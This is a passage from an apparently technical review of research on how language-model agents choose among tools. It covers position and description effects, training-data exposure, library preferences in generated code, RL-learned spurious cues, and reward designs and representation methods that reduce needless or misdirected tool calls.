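Their benchmark has ten groups of five services from RapidAPI, an online marketplace. The services in a group do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying the language of a text. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group, and the researchers removed any that favored one service. Each model saw every request five times, with the list of services rotated each time, and so made 500 choices per group.

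The table gives the total variation distance from equal shares for five of the seven models, averaged over the ten groups. The maximum is 0.8.

| Model | Preference among services | Preference among list positions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |

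For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an average of 37 percent of calls would have to move to a different service to make the shares equal. The imbalance varied widely between groups of services that do the same job. Some services for converting addresses to coordinates received ten times as many calls as others, while calls for identifying languages were spread more evenly. When a model did not strongly favor one service, it usually chose one near the top of the list.

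The five models in the table tended to favor the same services. The choices of GPT-3.5-turbo and of ToolLLaMA, an older model trained specifically to call tools, matched theirs less closely. Similar training text could explain the overlap. But all the models also received the same descriptions, and each may have chosen the service whose description best fitted the request.

### Training on one service's documentation

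For the training experiment, Blankenstein and colleagues chose a language-identification service called Text Language by API-Ninjas. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write documents about it in styles such as blog posts, release notes and troubleshooting guides. Each document had 1,100 to 1,300 words and repeated the service's name and description many times. About half also covered its parameters. The collection came to 3.5 million tokens, or roughly 2,400 documents, judging by the number of training steps.

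The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to predict this text, as in ordinary pre-training. The model never called the service during this training and received no reward for choosing it. They compared its choices among the five language-identification services before, during and after training.

| Point in the training | Service's share of calls | Calls out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6% | 3 |
| After one third | 12.2% | 61 |
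| After two thirds | 12.2% | 61 |
| End | 12.8% | 64 |

The service's share rose about twentyfold, far too much to be chance. It was still below an equal share, which would have been 20 percent, or 100 calls, so the training reduced the model's bias against the service. Blankenstein and colleagues say that exposure amplifies bias, but in this group it may have made the model's choices more even overall.

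Nearly all the change came in the first third of training. The remaining 1,600 or so documents added only three calls, a difference that could easily be chance. The weight updates shrank as training went on, which probably contributed to the plateau. But they were still substantial in the second third, so more repetition of the same kind probably would not have made the service dominant.

The experiment lacks a control to show whether the content of the documents mattered. Any training that made the model choose more evenly among the five services would also tend to raise the share of a service that started at 0.6 percent. Training a second copy of the model on the same amount of text about a different service in the group would test this. If the API-Ninjas service also gained 12 points in that copy, its documentation was not the cause.

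Because the experiment used one model and one service, it can show only that repeated descriptions can change a model's choice of tool without any practice in using it. It doesn't measure how large the effect would be for a service that the model already chose often, or for a larger model. It also doesn't show how much of the bias in the first table came from pre-training. One service's documentation is normally a tiny fraction of the pre-training text, but here it was the entire training set and the last thing the model learned.

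It is also unclear whether the model came to prefer the service's name, its description or both, since the documents repeated the same name and description that later appeared in the prompt. Renaming the service after training, as Lv and colleagues did with their map tools, would show whether the preference depended on the name.

### Position and wording

Changing the prompt without changing the weights shows how much a model's preference depends on how the tools are presented. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, did this with five newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard way of connecting applications to tools. The researchers offered the models two, three or five tools for the same task. In most tests, the tools differed in only one respect, such as the name or the parameters.

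When two tools for placing an order differed only in the name of the tool or of the server that provides it, all five models chose the one listed first in 92 to 100 percent of trials. Any preference between those names that the models had learned in training was too weak to overcome the effect of list position.

To separate wording from position, Li and colleagues used a standard statistical model of choice:

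P(tool i) = exp(βx_i + γ_i) / Σ_j exp(βx_j + γ_j)

Here x_i is 1 if tool i has one version of the wording and 0 if it has the other, β is the effect of the wording, and γ_i is the effect of being in position i. The odds of choosing one tool over another depend only on the differences between their wording and position terms. In a test with email tools, the effect of the parameter names for GPT-5.4 mini was 3.92, while the precisely estimated position effects ranged from 0.71 to 2.46 across models. Even with a position effect of 2.46, a tool with the favored parameter names would be chosen e^(3.92 − 2.46), or about 4.3, times as often as an otherwise equal tool listed above it.

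When two tools differed only in the name of the recipient field, `to` in one and `recipient_id` in the other, the models chose the tool with `recipient_id` in just 1 to 10 percent of trials.

Li and colleagues suggest that the drop for `recipient_id` occurred because the name implies an account number, whereas the requests gave an email address. Consistent with this, the drop disappeared when both fields had the same written explanation. Training frequency seems a less likely cause, because a tool that called the field `receiver` still got 35 to 51 percent of the calls, even though `to` is the more common name in real email tools. The models also chose a tool with a CC field whenever the user asked to copy somebody else, even if that tool came second. Their choices evidently depended on whether a tool suited the request, at least when the difference was clear.

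Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which edits to a tool's description increased its use more than tenfold. Training can't explain the increase, because the model's weights didn't change. Training may still have taught the model to respond to certain phrases, but that preference would benefit any tool whose description used them.

### What scrambling leaves unexplained

Blankenstein and colleagues also replaced parts of the tool information with random text and measured how far the distribution of calls shifted, again by total variation distance. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, scrambling all the descriptions, including those of the parameters, moved 45 percent of the calls. Scrambling only the description of the most popular service in each group moved 42 percent, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services moved 34 percent. Scrambling names had a smaller and less consistent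 effect.

These results suggest that the models' preferences depended more on the services' descriptions than on familiar names. However, the effects varied a lot between groups. In one group, swapping the descriptions of two services reversed their popularity, while in another it changed almost nothing.

It is also unclear what makes a description attractive. Of the seven features that Blankenstein and colleagues examined, the best predictor of a service's popularity was how similar its description was in meaning to the request. But all seven together, including length, readability and the number of promotional words, explained only 14 to 39 percent of the variation in popularity, depending on the model.

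Gemini's distance from equal shares rose from about 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.43 when random text replaced the tool descriptions. If descriptions alone explained the bias, the calls should have become more even. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that the models sometimes rely on hidden preferences that people can't easily interpret.

Those preferences needn't come from documentation seen in training. The scrambling left some technical details of the parameters intact, and the results for `recipient_id` show how much such details can matter. A model may also consistently prefer one random string to another. Older services, which had had more time to appear in training text, received slightly fewer calls. That correlation was weak (−0.14 to −0.20 in three models) and could be chance, and a service's age is a poor measure of how much people have written about it. But the correlation doesn't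 support the idea that exposure explains most of the bias.

An experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) removed the tool list, so that neither position nor description could influence the choice. Six open models each answered 300 requests ten times. Each model's most frequent choice for a request made up, on average, 61 to 78 percent of its answers, depending on the model. These habits must come from training, but the request also suggests a name, since a question about the weather leads to something like `get_weather`. The result therefore shows that models strongly tend toward particular tool names, which may have little to do with favoring one supplier over another.

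### Repetition within a session

An agent's prompt also includes its own earlier tool calls. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* reports that models tend to reuse tools they have already called in a conversation. They do so even after exchanges about other things, and sometimes choose the wrong tool as a result.

In Ye's experiment with groups of equivalent tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro often stayed with whichever group it had picked early. It had the same weights in every run, so a trained preference for a particular group can't explain why it settled on different groups in different runs. But training may well have made it prone to sticking with an early choice. After the experiment changed which group worked, it called the same combination of groups on every turn in 50 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for GPT-5.5.

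Ye then added an instruction to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch groups after a failure. Ye scored each model by multiplying the shares of its calls that went to the working group after each change, so a high score required adapting every time. The instruction raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. It made little difference for two less capable models, whose scores rose from 0.13 to 0.15 and from 0.25 to 0.32.

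To measure trained preferences, an experimenter therefore has to start a new session for each request and vary the order of the tools. Blankenstein and colleagues did both, but their main results still combine the effects of training with those of the tools' descriptions. Only the experiment with added documentation changed the training itself.

### Choosing at random from the suitable tools

Blankenstein and colleagues also propose a remedy that works whatever the cause of the bias. A small model, Qwen3-14B, first picks out the tools that can handle the request. A program then chooses one of these at random and offers only that tool to the main model.

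They tested the first step on 1,000 requests, each with eight candidate tools of which two to five were suitable. Of the tools the small model picked, 99.6 percent were suitable. It missed 11 percent of the suitable tools overall, and 23 percent when only two were suitable.

| GPT-4.1 mini | Preference among services | Preference among list positions |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing for itself | 0.338 | 0.422 |
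| With the remedy | 0.108 | 0.079 |

Some of the remaining bias probably comes from the small model, because tools that it regularly overlooks can't be chosen. One weather service also stayed below its equal share. Blankenstein and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 mini had trouble calling it correctly even when it was the only tool available.

The remedy suits only tools that are equally good, because random choice doesn't take quality into account. In the earlier example of five weather services, always calling the best one would succeed 90 percent of the time, while choosing at random would succeed 58 percent of the time. If a developer adds a better tool alongside an old one, random choice would send about half of the calls to the new tool. That would improve the results of an agent that ignores the new tool but worsen those of an agent that already prefers it.

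### Popular libraries and Python

Programmers usually handle common tasks, such as drawing a chart, by importing a library, which is a package of ready-made code. A model that writes programs also chooses a library by writing its name, much as it calls a tool. But the prompt usually contains no list of libraries, so neither list order nor descriptions can affect the choice. This makes libraries useful for studying preferences that come from training.

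In *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025), Twist, Harman and colleagues gave eight models 525 Python tasks that didn't name the libraries in their reference solutions. Each model answered every task three times. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that most often used NumPy, a library for numerical calculations, when it wasn't needed. The table counts a library as used for a task if any of the three answers imported it.

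| Library | Tasks where the reference solution uses it | Tasks where the model used it | Of these, tasks where the reference solution does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| NumPy | 220 | 371 | 165 (44%) |
| pandas | 232 | 255 | 58 (23%) |
| Matplotlib | 216 | 279 | 63 (23%) |
| scikit-learn | 98 | 95 | 5 (5%) |

For NumPy, the last figure ranged from 35 to 45 percent across the eight models (the table's 44 percent is 44.5 before rounding). Twist and colleagues call this use unneeded, giving the example of importing NumPy for simple calculations that Python can do without it. But a reference solution is only one way to do a task, and some of the answers with NumPy may be just as good. Counting a task if any of three answers used the library also overstates how often individual answers used it.

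The prompt required the models to use at least one external library, which could have encouraged unneeded imports. Twist and colleagues therefore repeated the test on two models without that requirement, and the same libraries still dominated. The models used external libraries much less only when they were told to avoid them.

Popularity alone doesn't lead to overuse. Models hardly ever used scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, when the reference solution didn't. Scikit-learn does more specialized jobs than NumPy, which can replace ordinary arithmetic in almost any program. A model probably imports a library out of habit only where the library could plausibly be useful.

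The models also favored older libraries over newer ones that do similar work. They used pandas, a 2010 library for tables of data, in 58 percent of the tasks, and never used Polars, a faster-growing alternative from 2020. When asked to start a web server project, they used Flask in 88 percent of answers and the newer FastAPI in 9 percent. Twist and colleagues measured growth by the number of people who had starred each project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Stars indicate interest but don't show that the newer library would have been better for these tasks.

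A second experiment let the models choose the programming language. The researchers asked each model 100 times for the initial code for each of five projects, including a platform for trading with minimal delay. They considered Python a poor choice for these projects, mostly because the programs had to be fast. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript was the most common in eight. No model used Rust, a language designed for fast and safe programs.

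When asked which language was best for a project, the models often recommended a different one from the one they used. For the trading platform, all eight put C++ or Rust first, but seven mostly wrote Python. Across all the projects, a model's top recommendation matched the language it used most in only seven of 40 cases.

The models therefore had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply when they started to write code. GPT-4o-mini wrote the trading platform in Python every time, but when the prompt told it to rank the suitable languages before writing code, it used C++ every time. Across two models and three prompts of this kind, the language that the model ranked first became its most common choice in 23 of 30 cases. Datta and colleagues, by contrast, found that reasoning rarely changes a choice of tool. Their tasks already asked the model to choose from a list, whereas a request for a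 trading platform doesn't ask it to choose a language.

### Is it training frequency?

These preferences are consistent with models favoring whatever appears most often in their training text. Pre-training makes common continuations more probable, and older libraries have had more time to accumulate examples. Frequency would also explain why the eight models had similar preferences, since many developers train their models on public code from GitHub. The experiment with the API-Ninjas service suggests that extra training text can change a model's choice.

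But Twist and colleagues couldn't measure how often each library appears in the training data, because companies rarely disclose that data. They also note that Python first led GitHub's count of contributors only in 2024, so an even sample of GitHub's code would probably not produce such a strong preference for Python. They suspect that model developers include extra Python in the training data or reward it in post-training. Proving that frequency causes a model's preference for a library would require training copies of the model on text that differs only in how often it mentions each library.

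A preference for popular tools may also be partly justified. *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants* (2025) finds that AI models write working code more often in popular languages and frameworks. If a model makes fewer mistakes with pandas than with Polars, pandas may be more useful to that model, even if an expert would do better with Polars. Twist and colleagues didn't have the models use each alternative to test this.

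Some preferences can't be due to general popularity. Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, looked at whether a model favors online services from the company that made it or from a close partner. They gave 13 models programming tasks that several companies' services could handle. For each of the ten models with such a connection, they calculated

bias = share of choices that went to the connected company − share in three unconnected models

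If a company's services are simply popular, both shares are high and the difference is near zero. Six of the ten models had a clearly positive bias, of up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and wrote ten files each, the bias reached 39.2 points. One reason may be that an early choice tends to carry over to later files. In the most extreme case, when a model had used the connected company's service in the first file, 90 percent of its choices for unrelated jobs in later files were also from that company.

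The cause could still be training frequency, because a company may train its model on more of its own documentation. It could also be post-training or deliberate choices by the company. Comparison with the three unconnected models can show only that something specific to the company's own model is involved.

Twist and colleagues tested models from 2022 to 2024 on starting new programs, but coding agents mostly work on existing ones. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes proposed by agents and found a much wider range of libraries. Only 1.3 percent of the changes added a new library to the project, so in most cases the project's developers had probably already chosen the libraries.

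*Precedent or Intent?* (2026) makes a more controlled comparison, using four recent coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The agents had the same defaults for six small programming decisions, such as how to name the fields in a response. With no existing code to follow, they kept to these defaults in 359 of 360 runs. When the existing code consistently did the opposite, they followed the code, also in 359 of 360 runs. A clear example of a different choice in the prompt can therefore override even a nearly absolute default.

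## Training tasks that link a tool to an irrelevant cue

A model can also learn to call a tool in response to something irrelevant in the user's request. If most of the training questions that need a web search happen to have the same label, the model may learn to search whenever the label appears. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created such coincidences deliberately. They put the misleading text in the question and trained with RL, whereas Lv and colleagues had found that SFT can tie a model's choices to tool names.

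The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with two tools, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions from Natural Questions and 500 math problems from DeepMath. In the basic set-up, the reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with no KL penalty. Training lasted only 30 steps of 64 questions each, so the model saw each question about twice and made eight attempts each time.

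In each training run, the researchers added one cue to all the questions of one kind and left the other kind unchanged. Three cues suggested searching: a source label containing `WEB_INDEX_742`, the tag `REFERENCE`, and an instruction to put the final answer between "answer" tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The other three suggested programming: the header of a Python notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script, and the tag `CODE`. None of the six cues indicates whether a question needs a tool.

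### Testing the cue by itself

Yang and colleagues then gave the model each test question twice, once with the cue and once without, so any difference in how often the model calls a tool is due to the cue. The table shows how often models searched the web on math problems after being trained with the cue on the factual questions. A search rarely helps with math problems. GSM8K is a set of simpler word problems that the models were not trained on.

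| Cue on the factual training questions | DeepMath, no cue | DeepMath, cue | GSM8K, no cue | GSM8K, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| `REFERENCE` tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer-format instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Notebook header | 1.8% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 1.3% |
| `CODE` tag | 1.2% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Script opening line | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

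All three search cues made the models search on math problems. The same cues had almost no effect before training, and they raised the search rate by less than 2 points in models trained without any cue, so the models learned during RL to associate the cues with searching.

A test of accuracy alone could easily miss this. With the web-index label, the model searched on about 40 percent of GSM8K problems but still solved 83.0 percent, compared with 84.4 percent without the label. The answer-format instruction lowered accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 percent. The model searched on fewer than 10 percent of those problems, so the searches can't explain the whole drop even if every one of them led to a wrong answer. The instruction must also have lowered accuracy in some other way.

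### How reliable the cue has to be

In these runs, the cue appeared on every factual question and on no math problem. For the answer-format instruction, Yang and colleagues also tried weaker correlations. They measured correlation as the share of questions with the cue that were meant for the search tool.

| Correlation | Rise in searches on DeepMath | Rise in searches on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 points | 9.5 points |
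| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect nearly disappears somewhere between 80 and 70 percent. The small rises at 50 and 60 percent are about the same size as those in a model trained without the cue. Each level had only one training run, and nobody has repeated the test with another cue, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

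To see why a strong correlation is a problem, suppose that half of 1,000 training questions carry a cue. The table shows how many questions of each kind there would be at correlations of 95 and 60 percent.

| Training question | Useful tool | 95% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue + "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" | Search | 475 | 300 |
| Cue + "What is the remainder of 7^50 divided by 13?" | Python | 25 | 200 |
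| "Who designed the Sydney Opera House?" | Search | 25 | 200 |
| "What is the remainder of 7^50 divided by 13?" | Python | 475 | 300 |

If the cue matches the useful tool in 95 percent of 1,000 questions, the rule "search if the cue is there" picks the useful tool for 950 of them. At 60 percent, it does so for only 600. A model that chooses by the subject of the question picks the useful tool every time.

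RL doesn't compare these rules directly. Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the opera house question with the cue. Four attempts use search, and three of them succeed. Only one of the other four succeeds, so GRPO makes search more likely on this prompt.

The prompt contains both a factual question and the cue, and the reward doesn't indicate which of them made the search useful. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the update can make it search more on other factual questions and on other prompts with the cue. After training on hundreds of such questions, the cue alone may trigger a search, whether or not the prompt needs one.

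The 25 math problems with the cue should counteract this, but only if searching makes the model lose its reward, and a needless search in a successful attempt does not. This would explain why exceptions work much faster in some other settings, where the mistake does lose the reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, where an agent that missed it got no reward, greatly reduced the problem.

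A calculation in Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, suggests how a threshold could arise. They studied a small model that learned multiplication from a faulty checker, which accepted the same wrong answer on a share u of the problems. If the model's average success rate is V, that answer scores 1 − V where the checker accepts it and −V where it doesn't. In the simplest case, the overall push is

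u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

so training reinforces the answer only if u is greater than V. With a success rate of 60 percent, for example, an answer that earns the reward on 80 percent of problems becomes more common, and one that earns it on 50 percent becomes rarer. A habit of searching at a cue might behave similarly. In that case longer training could weaken it, because V rises as the model improves. But the formula assumes that all problems affect each other equally, and in the experiments the size of the training steps also mattered, so it can't predict a threshold of 70 to 80 percent for tools.

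### Learning the tool, and the meaning of the cue

The programming cues had little effect when the researchers added them to the math problems in training, where Python was the useful tool. On factual questions, these cues raised the rate of Python calls by at most 5.2 points, and the cue with the largest effect made a difference of 4.1 points even in a model trained without it. Yang and colleagues argue that the model had learned to use search but not Python, so it had no successful habit of using Python to associate with the cue. During training, its accuracy on validation questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent for factual questions but stayed between 45 and 50 percent for math.

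"Competence" may be the wrong word, because the untrained model was already better at the math test (58 percent) than at the factual one (25 percent). The difference was in how much it improved on each. GRPO strengthens a connection between a cue and a tool only while calls to that tool get more reward than the alternatives, so training won't increase calls to Python if the model gains nothing from them. The results therefore suggest that shortcuts form while a model is learning to use a tool. The paper proposes that more capable models are more vulnerable, but the results don't show this because they don't compare models of different ability.

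The cue's meaning also mattered. In the first table, all six cues accompanied the same factual questions equally reliably, but the programming cues raised searches by at most 3.5 points. The fairest comparison is between `REFERENCE` and `CODE`, both short tags at the start of the question. On GSM8K, `REFERENCE` raised the search rate by 20 points, while `CODE` didn't raise it. When the researchers instead put the search cues on the math problems, they didn't noticeably increase Python calls.

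Pre-training probably explains the difference, since a model trained on a lot of web text already associates references with looking things up. The answer-format instruction fits this explanation less well, because it has little to do with searching but had one of the largest effects.

### A reward for necessary calls

Yang and colleagues' remedy was to change the reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × number of unnecessary calls

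Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary from the question, the tool and the text of the call. Its instructions defined a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer correctly without the tool, which excluded calls made for convenience or double-checking.

In models trained with the three search cues, this reward reduced searches on math problems to between 0.0 and 0.3 percent, with or without the cue. Accuracy on GSM8K with the cue rose from 82–86 percent to 92–93 percent. But Yang and colleagues report these results only for math, where a model that never searched would do just as well, so we don't know whether the models still searched when a factual question required it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* describes a similar case, in which RL without the zoom tool reduced Qwen2.5-VL's harmful calls mainly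 because the model stopped calling the tool, not because it chose better.

The penalty is also large enough for the judge's mistakes to matter. If the judge wrongly labels a useful search unnecessary, a correct answer gets a reward of only 0.5, so searching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than 50 percentage points. The entire gain from ordinary RL on the factual questions was about 30 points. A judge that often made this mistake could train the model to stop using a tool it needs.

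Such mistakes are likely because whether a tool is needed depends on the model. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same 4,000 arithmetic problems ten times each without a calculator. They counted a model as needing the calculator for a problem if it failed that problem at least once. Qwen3-8B needed it on 14 percent of the problems and Llama-3.2-3B on 52 percent. A judge that assesses need only for a "competent model" can't be right about both. Yang and colleagues don't report how often their judge was right. According to *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), earlier benchmarks that did check their judges usually gave a single figure from a small sample, which doesn't show on which tasks a judge fails.

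Other methods don't use a judge to decide whether a tool was needed. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) treats the model's successful attempts without tools as evidence that it didn't need them. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, subtract 0.05 from the reward for every call in a correct attempt. When RL rewarded only the final answer, the number of turns in which a 7-billion-parameter model called Python rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Further training with the penalty reduced the average number of these turns on three math tests from 5.1 to 1.7, while accuracy fell by only 1.1 points. The penalty is small enough that a call still increases the expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than about 5 points.

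### When concentration on one tool is useful

A sharp rise in calls to one tool is not by itself evidence of a shortcut. *AuTAgent* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used RL to teach Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct to choose among six tools for questions about sound recordings. A second model, which the training doesn't change, answers the questions using the tools' output. The table compares the trained agent with an untrained one that chose by reading the tool descriptions. MMAU and MMAR are two sets of multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds.

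| | Untrained | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to the tempo tool | 149 | 570 |
| Calls to the emotion tool | 413 | 90 |
| Questions without any tool | 234 | 41 |
| Accuracy on MMAU | 51.2% | 54.2% |
| Accuracy on MMAR | 37.5% | 41.3% |

Tong and colleagues had also tested each of the six tools by using it on every MMAU question. The tempo tool did best, with an accuracy of 52.2 percent, compared with 50.0 percent without tools. The emotion tool, which the untrained agent called most often, lowered accuracy. RL shifted the agent's calls toward a better tool. The trained agent also scored 2 points higher than always using the tempo tool, so it had learned more than to call the same tool every time. Its choices also helped a different answering model, GPT-4o Audio, whose accuracy on MMAU rose from 57.4 percent without tools to 66.8 percent.

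Tong and colleagues credit their reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer with tools and subtracts 1 if the answer without tools was already correct. A plain reward for correct answers led to more calls per question (1.62 instead of 1.30) and lower accuracy on MMAU (51.4 percent). It isn't clear why the subtraction would help, because it lowers the reward of every attempt at a question by the same amount, and GRPO cancels this out by subtracting the group average. The paper's pseudocode doesn't subtract the group average, and the new reward could make a difference only in that version.

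In *VisualToolAgent (VisTA)*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used RL to train an agent to choose among nine chart-reading tools, which the prompt identified only by number and general type. Over training, the agent came to favor the tools that gave higher accuracy. At the start, how often it used a tool had almost no correlation with the accuracy that the tool gave on its own. By the end, the correlation was above 0.8.

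Average accuracy can still hide needless calls, because a tool may help with some questions and hurt with others. *To Call or Not to Call* shows this by running a model on each question twice, once without tools and once with a forced web search. For GPT-OSS-120B, the search improved 44 percent of the answers that had been poor or mediocre without it, but worsened 32 percent of those that had been good.

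Two tests on the same questions can therefore distinguish a shortcut from useful concentration on one tool. The first, which Yang and colleagues used, is to add or remove the suspected cue and check whether the agent's calls change. The second is to block the tool on the questions where the agent chose it and check whether success falls. If it does, the tool was useful there. If the cue changes the calls and blocking the tool does not lower success, the agent has learned a shortcut.

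Tong and colleagues didn't run either test, so some of the 570 tempo calls may be habit. Blocking the tempo tool on those questions would show how many of the calls contributed to a correct answer. This would work even if nobody knew what had triggered the calls, as is usually the case when nobody planted a cue in the training data.

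## Unseen applications: what carries over from familiar tools

An agent may also tie what it learns about a tool to the application the tool belongs to. Practice searching for songs in a music app should help an agent search for products in an online shop, but only if the agent has learned how to search in general. Fang and colleagues studied this kind of transfer in the AppWorld experiment in which PAFT's altered examples lowered success with unseen tools.

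AppWorld has nine apps with 463 functions, which an agent calls by writing short pieces of Python code. The agent looks up the functions in a built-in manual and has at most 40 turns per task. Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on 90 tasks. They held out two apps, Amazon and Gmail, which the manual covered only during the test. In the test, 168 tasks needed only familiar apps and 417 needed at least one unseen app.

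Tongyi DeepResearch could ignore its new visual tools and keep searching the web, but an agent can't use its old tools to buy something on Amazon. The experiment therefore measures how well skill carries over to new tools more than which of two suitable tools an agent prefers.

### Calls that cluster by app

After GRPO, Fang and colleagues plotted the 9-billion-parameter model's hidden state at the last token of each tool call and found that the states clustered by app. The state for an Amazon search lay close to those for other Amazon calls that did quite different things, and far from the state for a Spotify search. Fang and colleagues argue that such a model can't easily apply its experience with one app's search function to another's, so it tries unrelated functions until something works.

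In one example, an agent had to buy earbuds on Amazon and choose the cheaper of two ways to gift-wrap them. By its 25th call, the GRPO agent had put the earbuds in the cart, found the cheaper wrapping, and looked up the user's payment card and address. It only had to place the order, but it used its last ten calls on things like the browsing history, the wish list and product reviews, and ran out of turns.

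The clusters suggest a mechanism for this behavior but don't prove it. The text of a call contains the app's name, and the hidden state also reflects the task so far, so calls to the same app would probably cluster even in a model that transferred its skills well. A two-dimensional plot mainly shows the largest differences between calls, and the model could still use smaller ones to recognize a search. Fang and colleagues also don't show the same plot for the model before GRPO, so the clusters may already have been there.

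The success rates don't show a clear problem with new apps either. The 9-billion-parameter GRPO agent solved 70.8 percent of the tasks with familiar apps and 61.2 percent of those with the unseen apps, Amazon and Gmail. But four general-purpose models that had no training on these tasks, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, also did 3 to 15 points worse on the Amazon and Gmail tasks, so those tasks are probably harder.

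### Rewarding calls that match a recording

A reward for success alone doesn't distinguish useful calls from wasted ones, so some developers reward individual calls. *MatchTIR* (Qu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compares the agent's calls with a recorded solution. In the version that Fang and colleagues tested, an algorithm pairs each recorded call with at most one of the agent's calls, choosing the pairs that are most similar overall. Only paired calls earn this reward (*HiDiffTIR*, 2026). The training combines this reward with a score for the whole attempt.

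Suppose the recorded solution is to search for a product, add it to the cart and place the order. An agent that also checks whether the shop offers gift-wrapping gets no credit for that call. In a familiar app the check may be wasted, but in an unseen app it may be how the agent finds out what the functions do.

| Model and training | AppWorld, seen tools | AppWorld, unseen tools | FTRL, seen tools | FTRL, unseen tools |
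|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, GRPO | 58.33% | 56.83% | 34.82 | 60.40 |
| 4 billion, MatchTIR | 69.05% | 53.96% | 39.91 | 50.41 |
| 9 billion, GRPO | 70.83% | 61.15% | 38.70 | 61.20 |
| 9 billion, MatchTIR | 75.60% | 58.27% | 48.41 | 45.36 |

With the smaller model, MatchTIR solved 18 more of the 168 AppWorld tasks with familiar apps and 12 fewer of the 417 with unseen ones. A loss of 12 tasks could be chance, but the pattern is the same for both models and both benchmarks. It also holds for other methods that reward individual steps. Fang and colleagues compared five such methods, including MatchTIR, with GRPO. Across 20 comparisons, scores with seen tools rose in 19, and scores with unseen tools fell in 19. The comparisons aren't independent, because five of them share each GRPO baseline, so one lucky GRPO run would affect all five.

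The agents' calls help explain the losses. Fang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol sort each call on the unseen-app tasks into direct steps toward the goal, useful trials that revealed something new and relevant, and wasted trials. Its labels matched human reviewers' on 86 percent of 200 sampled calls. The MatchTIR agent made fewer calls per task than the GRPO agent (20.9 versus 31.6), but also fewer useful trials (4.2 versus 10.5), which account for more than half of the difference in calls. In the earbuds task, the MatchTIR agent stopped after 15 calls without trying to check out.

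This makes a tool habit worse in a way the test on familiar apps can't detect, so a developer who looked only at that test would conclude that MatchTIR was a clear improvement.

### Grouping calls by what they do

Fang and colleagues propose a remedy, ToolCompass, that changes the model's internal representations and leaves the reward unchanged. GPT-5.6 Sol first sorted AppWorld's functions into 14 classes, such as searching, creating, deleting, sending, and transferring money. Three people who checked the labels agreed with one another about 89 percent of the time. Training uses only the labels of the seen tools.

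During GRPO, a small added network converts the hidden state at the end of each call into a vector z of length 1, which is simply a direction. Each class k has a prototype μ_k, a running average of the directions of its calls. The method then computes the probability that a call belongs to class k:

p(k | z) = exp(μ_k · z / 0.4) / Σ_j exp(μ_j · z / 0.4)

The product μ_k · z is 1 if the call points in exactly the same direction as the prototype and 0 if the two are at right angles. The main loss is

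L = −log p(correct class | z)

averaged over all calls. With only three classes, for example, a search whose products with the prototypes are 0.8 for searching, 0.2 for sending and 0 for deleting has a probability of 74 percent of being a search, and a loss of 0.31. If all three products were equal, the probability would be 33 percent and the loss 1.10. Training therefore pulls searches in different apps toward the same direction. A further loss pushes the classes apart. Both have a small weight next to the GRPO objective, and the developer discards the added network and the prototypes after training, so they don't slow the agent down.

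ToolCompass raised success with unseen apps from 56.8 to 64.8 percent for the smaller model and from 61.2 to 70.0 percent for the larger one. These are averages over three training runs, which differed by only one or two points, so the gains are unlikely to be due to luck in training.

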